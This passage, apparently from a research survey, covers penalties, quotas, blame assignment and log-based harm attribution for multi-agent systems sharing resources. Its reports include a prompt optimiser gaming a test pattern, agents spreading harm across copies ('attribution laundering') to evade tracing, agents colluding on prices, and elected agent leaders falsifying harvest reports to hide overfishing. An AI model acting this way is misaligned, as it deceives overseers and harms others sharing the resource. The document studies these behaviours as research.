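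When agents have different owners, the owners may have to share real money, and each agent's share matters again. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how language models respond to their share. In a text game, an agent could earn 0.35 by answering its own question, or give that up and pay a cost k to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's case and warn it. In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that the warning led to a team success worth 1, of which the agent received a share α. Checking therefore earned the agent more only if α exceeded 0.35 + k, although it benefited the team at every k tested.

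GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was slightly below this boundary and always checked when it was slightly above. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 per cent of the cases where doing so lowered its payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent, though both could correctly say which choice had the higher payoff. In some of their explanations, they put the other agent's safety first. A planner who sets shares by Holmström's reasoning would therefore predict GPT-5.6 Sol's choices very well and Claude Fable 5's hardly at all.

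Malenfant also found that rewarding a good team result doesn't guarantee careful work. A program rewrote the instructions for another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score in the full game. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, where the option that looked most attractive was always the dangerous one. Success dropped to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

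### Splitting a penalty by blame

The planner can try to work out how much of the penalty each agent deserves, instead of giving every agent the whole penalty. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) does this for robots that cause harm only in combination. For example, warehouse robots block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once.

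Their method, RECON, starts with robots that have each planned the best way to do their own job. A central monitor computes the joint penalty for the resulting side effects. For each robot, it then asks how low the penalty could have been if only the things that robot controls, such as the size of its shelf, had been different. The robot's raw score is

b = ½ × (largest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty the robot could have achieved),

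plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The monitor divides the current penalty among the robots in proportion to these scores, and the robots plan again.

Suppose the largest possible penalty is 10 and the current one is 6. Robot A could have reduced it to 2, and robot B couldn't have reduced it at all. Their scores are 7 and 5, so A gets 3.5 of the penalty and B gets 2.5. The shares sum to the full penalty, but B gets a large share of a penalty it couldn't have reduced, because every robot's score includes the largest possible penalty, which makes the shares more equal.

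Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulations. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots had to keep food away from smelly bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves through corridors. They compared RECON with the difference reward and the considerate reward, which they had adapted to the task. With half of the robots replanning, RECON produced lower side-effect penalties than either in all three settings and with varying numbers of robots. It was slightly slower, taking 12.4 minutes on the warehouse problem with 100 robots, compared with 10.0 for the difference reward and 9.1 for the considerate reward.

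They also ran two real robots on delivery tasks in a room where some side effects were unavoidable.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No attempt to avoid them | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| RECON with learned generalisation | 10.3% |

The gap is large, but blame assignment may not account for all of it. This version of RECON uses a learned model to extend the penalties to situations the robots haven't yet met, and the other two methods had no such model. The printed formula for the difference reward also compares the current penalty with the largest one the robot could have caused, rather than the smallest, so the blame it assigns is never positive. If the experiments used that formula, they were a poor test of difference rewards.

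RECON's penalties are not prices either, because the robots avoid side effects only where this doesn't make them worse at their own tasks. Even an enormous harm wouldn't justify a short detour. The monitor also has to know the penalty function and see what every robot is carrying, which is far more information than the single reading an ambient penalty uses.

### Tracing harm in agent logs

On a platform for language-model agents, a planner may not know which agents caused a harm even with a complete log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that a failure often has several plausible explanations instead of one root cause. Because a closer reading of the log may not identify the cause, other researchers rerun the events it records. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step of a run, lets the run continue, and measures how much the probability of each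 outcome shifts. It uses Shapley values when steps interact. The method passed tests on artificial cases with known causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for making such reruns a reporting standard.

Replaying a log without one agent at a time amounts to the but-for test, and it has the same blind spot. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, warn that agents could exploit this through "attribution laundering", in which they spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them changes nothing. They propose to compare removing agents singly with removing them all:

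ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all),

where v is the drop in the probability of harm when the replay leaves those agents out. For the two poisoners, removing both prevents the harm and removing either one doesn't, so ρ is 1. If the harm had needed both drums, removing either would have prevented it, and ρ would be −1. A value near 1 tells an investigator that the group did the harm even though each member looks innocent.

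The measure can miss redundancy in more complicated cases. Suppose a harm occurs only if agent C acts together with A or B. Removing C prevents the harm and removing A or B alone doesn't, so ρ is 0, the same as if C had acted alone. Sardianos and colleagues would report Shapley shares alongside ρ. Here the shares are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B, which distinguishes this case from one where C acted alone. A high ρ can also have a harmless cause, because engineers often run several copies of an agent so that the system survives if one fails.

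A bigger worry is that the agents suspected of causing the harm may write the log. HANSARD would therefore record every model call, tool call, message, memory entry and delegated task from outside the agents' control, and number the entries so that missing ones can be noticed. It treats an agent's account of its own reasoning as something to explain, not as evidence of what caused the harm. A claim about cause would require a replay, and naming the company or person behind an agent would also require matching records from independent organisations.

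Nobody has yet built or tested HANSARD. Replays may be impossible when a provider changes its model without notice, and Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether recording this much would be affordable on a busy platform. Even with a perfect replay, the court would still have to choose how to divide the harm, and they cite a 2026 study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

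## Language-model agents sharing a resource

Most of the learning agents described so far learned their behaviour from a reward that the designer could change. Operators of language-model agents can rarely change the reward, because they take a model that a developer has already trained for general use, give it instructions and connect it to tools. They can't influence such an agent by adding a penalty to its training reward, so a charge or a quota has to take another form.

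### How a charge reaches the agent

The operator can write the charge into the prompt, for example by telling the agent that it loses two points for every ton of fish above ten. This works only if the agent does the arithmetic and acts on the result. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether models follow stated payoffs. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in environmental policy games, using one of four small open models. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, each agent did best by choosing the option that harmed the environment. When the prompt described each agent's role and motives, the four almost never all chose that option, even when they were given the full payoff table. Without the descriptions, all four agents chose it in 65 to 90 per cent of cases with two Qwen models, but still didn't with the Llama and Mistral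 models. Ignoring the payoffs happened to protect the environment in these games, but an agent that ignores a profit from polluting may also ignore a tax on it.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two-seller markets 90 times under each of three regimes: no rule, a written ban on collusion, and a system that detected collusion and imposed sanctions. The written ban brought no reliable improvement over having no rule, while the sanctions system cut severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs.

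The effect of a budget deduction depends less on how the agent interprets the rule. Suppose an agent has 100 credits a day for a shared service, and a request costs 1 credit normally and 4 when the service is crowded. An agent that plans its spending will wait until the service is less crowded, while one that doesn't will run out of credits after 25 crowded requests.

The environment can also enforce a limit directly. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for agents that share one account with a model provider. The scheduler controls how many requests go through at once and when to retry those that fail. Without it, each agent retries independently, which adds load just when the service is overloaded. A limit like this matters most when some agents restrain their use less than others, because Reid and colleagues point out that agents that show restraint with a shared resource quickly lose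 out to those that don't.

### GovSim

Many of the later experiments build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the agents can catch nothing more. A run counts as a success if the fish last 12 months. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

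The agents can take a total of 50 tons of fish a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each, but the effect of a small excess grows quickly. If one agent takes 11 tons in the first month and everyone takes 10 after that, the stock starts the next six months at 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons. In month 7, the stock is too small for each agent to take 10 tons.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models without imposing any rule on catches. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource in 53.3 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40 per cent. Most of the others never succeeded. Several emptied the lake in the first month, so each agent caught only 20 tons in total. Careful fishing would have given each agent 120 tons over the year.

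Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Conversation between agents reduced overuse by 21 per cent. But when a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate dropped from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

These results are from 2024, and models have improved since. van Erven (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reran the simulation and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Explicitly stating the limits helped older models a lot, while newer models did better than older ones when the limits were not stated.

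### Failing to foresee, or gaining from harm

A Pigouvian penalty is meant for an agent that understands the situation and still gains from doing harm. Suppose the five agents together are taking 50 tons from a full lake and one of them takes another ton. Next month's stock will be 2 tons lower, so the group has to catch 2 tons less to let the lake recover. If the agents share this loss equally, the one that overfished gains 1 ton and loses 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6, while the others lose 1.6 between them. A penalty of 1.6 tons turns its gain into a loss of 1 ton, which is also the group's net loss.

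While the total catch is below 50 tons, catching an extra ton does no harm because the fish stock still recovers fully. The right penalty therefore jumps from zero to 1.6 at 50 tons, and a planner would probably find it easier to limit each agent to 10 tons.

An agent that empties the lake in the first month has a different problem, because it gives up 100 tons of its own future catch. Telling it how many fish will be left next month may be enough to stop it. A penalty could also stop it, since the planner has already done the forecasting, but it would work mainly as a warning.

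Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tried to distinguish the two problems. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 drew electricity from a shared reserve that replenished itself. Each agent had instructions to keep its own power on. The agents couldn't communicate, and no rule limited their withdrawals.

All three models preserved the reserve when its fastest rate of replenishment covered their demand, and overused it when demand was higher. In the scarcest setting, early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, and within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it replenishes fastest. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's. The models acted more like impatient agents,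 which suggests that the overuse came from short-sightedness rather than a conflict between private and shared interests. A limit on withdrawals could protect the reserve in either case, but the experiment didn't include one.

Incentives matter more in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, including one with a shared resource. The prompts asked for either selfish or public-spirited strategies, which the models turned into code. This made it easy to run groups of 4 to 256 agents. They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. None of the games had a rule discouraging selfishness, and when these users played in larger groups, they ended up with mostly selfish strategies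 and low welfare.

Group size matters here for the same reason as when polluters share the damage they cause. In one of the games, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 points in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A player who understands this still scores higher by keeping the point, unless others will respond to the contribution. Charging players 1 point for keeping theirs would make contributing the better choice in either group.

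### One agent with power over the pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one of four agents more power. The agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. Ordinary agents can take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last but can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. Borah tested eleven models. For six of them, the table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

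| | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, but the overall decline is large. Greed explains it less well than one might expect, because a selfish king earns more over the whole game by leaving money in the pool. An agent earns 1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever is left in the pool in dollars. If the other three agents take $15 each, $75 remains. A king that then takes $15 leaves $60 and earns 5 + 15 = 20. A king that takes all $75 earns 25, but ends the game and gives up about 20 in each of the next 11 rounds. The GPT-4o mini king took 96 per cent of the remainder on average, and its pool lasted one round.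 In the runs where the pool survived and that Borah describes in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a selfish king with foresight would.

The boss and king versions also nearly test a quota, because they differ mainly in the $30 limit. Without the limit, GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the average for the six models fell from 47 to 23 per cent. The limit was loose, because four agents taking $30 each would empty the pool at once. A limit of $15 each would have guaranteed that the pool survived.

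### Norms, votes and laws the agents write

Agents can also make their own rules. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource without knowing exactly how their payoffs depend on their actions. Each round, every agent proposes a norm in plain language, and the group votes for one. Agents can also give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and each decides whom to punish. Groups built on different models differed systematically in how well they cooperated. Gupta and colleagues also tested the design on ten simple rule-based agents, whose cooperation faded once the researchers turned punishment off.

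Punishment by other agents has its own incentive problem, because each agent would rather leave it to someone else. In a ten-player game from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), a player who takes a token from the pool gains 1 but loses 0.3 because the pool shrinks. The other nine players lose 2.7 between them. A player can pay 1 token to fine a member of their group 2, more than the 0.7 a player nets by taking one token. But the punisher gets back only 0.3 for every token the fine keeps in the pool, so the fine has to save at least four tokens for the punisher to come out ahead.

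In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the environment enforces laws that the agents write. Five agents share a GovSim fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round to avoid starving. After fishing, the agents discuss the situation and write laws as short Python programs. The laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between agents' accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member. A checker tests each proposal, and the agents vote on the valid ones. Laws that pass apply in every later round.

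Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with 40 runs in each condition. A run succeeded if it reached the last round without anyone starving, even if the group had expelled someone.

| | Sustainable catch by the end | Catch five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
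| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-made laws raised success by 22.5 percentage points under abundance. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive. The benefit disappeared under duress and fatal scarcity.

When five agents need 35 units in total and only 28 are available, no catch limit can feed them all. Expelling one agent would reduce the need to exactly 28. The agents often drafted laws to do this, but passed only 1.6 per cent of those whose test report named the victim. The wording of the ballot strongly affected approval. When Rehm repeatedly put one expulsion law to a vote, agents approved it 8 per cent of the time if the report named the victim, and 55 per cent if the expulsion would happen only in a later round.

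Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units raised success under fatal scarcity to 27.5 per cent. In ten of the eleven successful runs, the agents shared the money and kept all five members. The final shortfall is 7 units a round, so 100 units could cover it for 14 rounds. A tax on catches could build such a reserve while fish were plentiful. The revenue could then keep agents alive later, whereas in the reservoir the revenue from a penalty is only a transfer.

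Extended reasoning produced the same success rate, but all eleven of those successes involved expelling members. Rehm's agents chose their own laws, so the experiment can't show whether a catch limit works better than a penalty.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to compare a tax, a quota and a sanction for language-model agents in the same environment. One of the closest is *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), which compares a Pigouvian tax with instructions to be altruistic in a simulated economy of farming and fishing households. With the tax, the economy kept both farming and fishing, and the poorest and richest households were both wealthier than under the instructions. But the researchers built the tax into the payoffs from which they computed the equilibrium, so the result doesn't show how a language model would respond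 to being taxed. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets taxes for up to 100 others, but the taxes are on income rather than on shared harms.

GovSim would be a good place to run the missing comparison. Groups of the same model, with the same instructions and access to conversation, could fish under one of these conditions:

- no rule;
- a written request to take no more than 10 tons each;
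- a penalty of 1.6 tons for each ton above the sustainable total, which the environment deducts from the catch of whoever exceeded 10 tons;
- a limit of 10 tons that the environment enforces;
- a fine after the stock has fallen, for the agents that took more than their share.

Half of the groups in each condition should get a forecast of next month's stock. If the forecast alone prevents collapse, the agents mainly lacked understanding, but if groups with the forecast overfish unless they also face the penalty, they mainly lacked an incentive. The agents should differ in how much they value fish, because otherwise equal quotas would divide the catch as well as a price does. Some runs should let agents hide part of their catch.

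Such an experiment would need more runs than most of these studies used. A researcher would need about 70 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in survival from 52.5 to 75 per cent.

### Fees, markets and metered compute

Proposals for deployed agents have gone further than the experiments. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee for adding redundant data to a database that many agents search, because near-duplicate entries make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. When an agent submits an entry, a program would compare it with verified entries already in the database and set the fee. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and low for new, verifiable information.

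This fee is close to a Pigouvian penalty, but similarity is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a duplicate adds 0.01 cents to the cost of every search that encounters it. The harm is 10 cents if 1,000 searches encounter it and zero if none do, but the similarity score is the same in both cases. An agent could also lower the score by rewording its text. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful and that using the fee more widely would require estimates of the value of information for each kind of problem. A platform might do better to measure the harm a new entry adds by rerunning recent searches on a copy of the database, with and without the entry.

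They also suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents, to discourage spam and rapid-fire requests. Like the flat transaction tax in SWARM, these taxes would also fall on harmless interactions.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which each user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency and bids for computing power, data or priority. An auction price can reflect what other bidders give up, but not harm to people who aren't bidding. The paper mentions the carbon footprint of running agents as an externality, which an auction among the agents wouldn't price without a separate charge. More capable agents may also bid more effectively, even with equal starting amounts. The paper recommends small pilots, such as managing a campus energy grid or dividing water within a farming district.

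Computing power is easier to measure than most harms, and an agent can't run without it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an agent affects should decide how much computing power it gets. Supporters and objectors pay in a special currency. For each side, a formula adds up the square roots of the payments and squares the total. If support exceeds opposition by a sufficient margin, the agent receives a computing budget as a signed licence that the chip checks. Independent safety evaluations set a ceiling on the budget, however strong the support.

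The formula favours broad support over large payments. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters pay 4 each and together score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector pays 36 and scores 36. The supporters win, although they paid only 20 in total. This keeps a rich objector from blocking a useful agent. But if the payments reflect what people stand to gain or lose, the approved agent would badly harm one person and slightly benefit five, leaving the group with a net loss of 16.

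The budget is a quota on computing, so it limits harm only as far as harm depends on computing. An agent can do a lot of damage with one request that uses little computing. Chandra and colleagues restrict the proposal to agents whose effects are reversible and grow with the computing they use, and exclude catastrophic harm. They consider the main unsolved problem to be that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it.

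All three proposals seem to be untested on deployed agents. Chandra and colleagues prove results about a model with a single agent, and the chip licences exist only as prototypes.

Charging for harm also raises the problem of tracing it through the agents' logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places a harmful order. Five things contributed to the harm: the seller's web page, the search tool that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the authority that allowed the purchase, and the review process that let it happen again.

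Whoever sets the price may also benefit from getting it wrong. A platform that keeps the fees can profit from charging too much, and has little reason to charge for harm to people who aren't its customers. Electing the price-setter doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In the simulated fishery of *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), elected leaders write the harvest reports and can falsify them to hide their own overfishing.

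Even an honest platform's actual prices may differ from its published ones. In *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined a live platform, created by one of them, that taxes the earnings of its 22 agents and rewards contributions that others build on. The platform announced a tenfold reward for such contributions, but its code imposed several conditions and typically paid 2.8 times the base amount. From late November 2026, it also gave every type of contribution the same base reward, while the published rules still listed different amounts. An agent that relied on those rules to choose its actions would have responded to the wrong prices.
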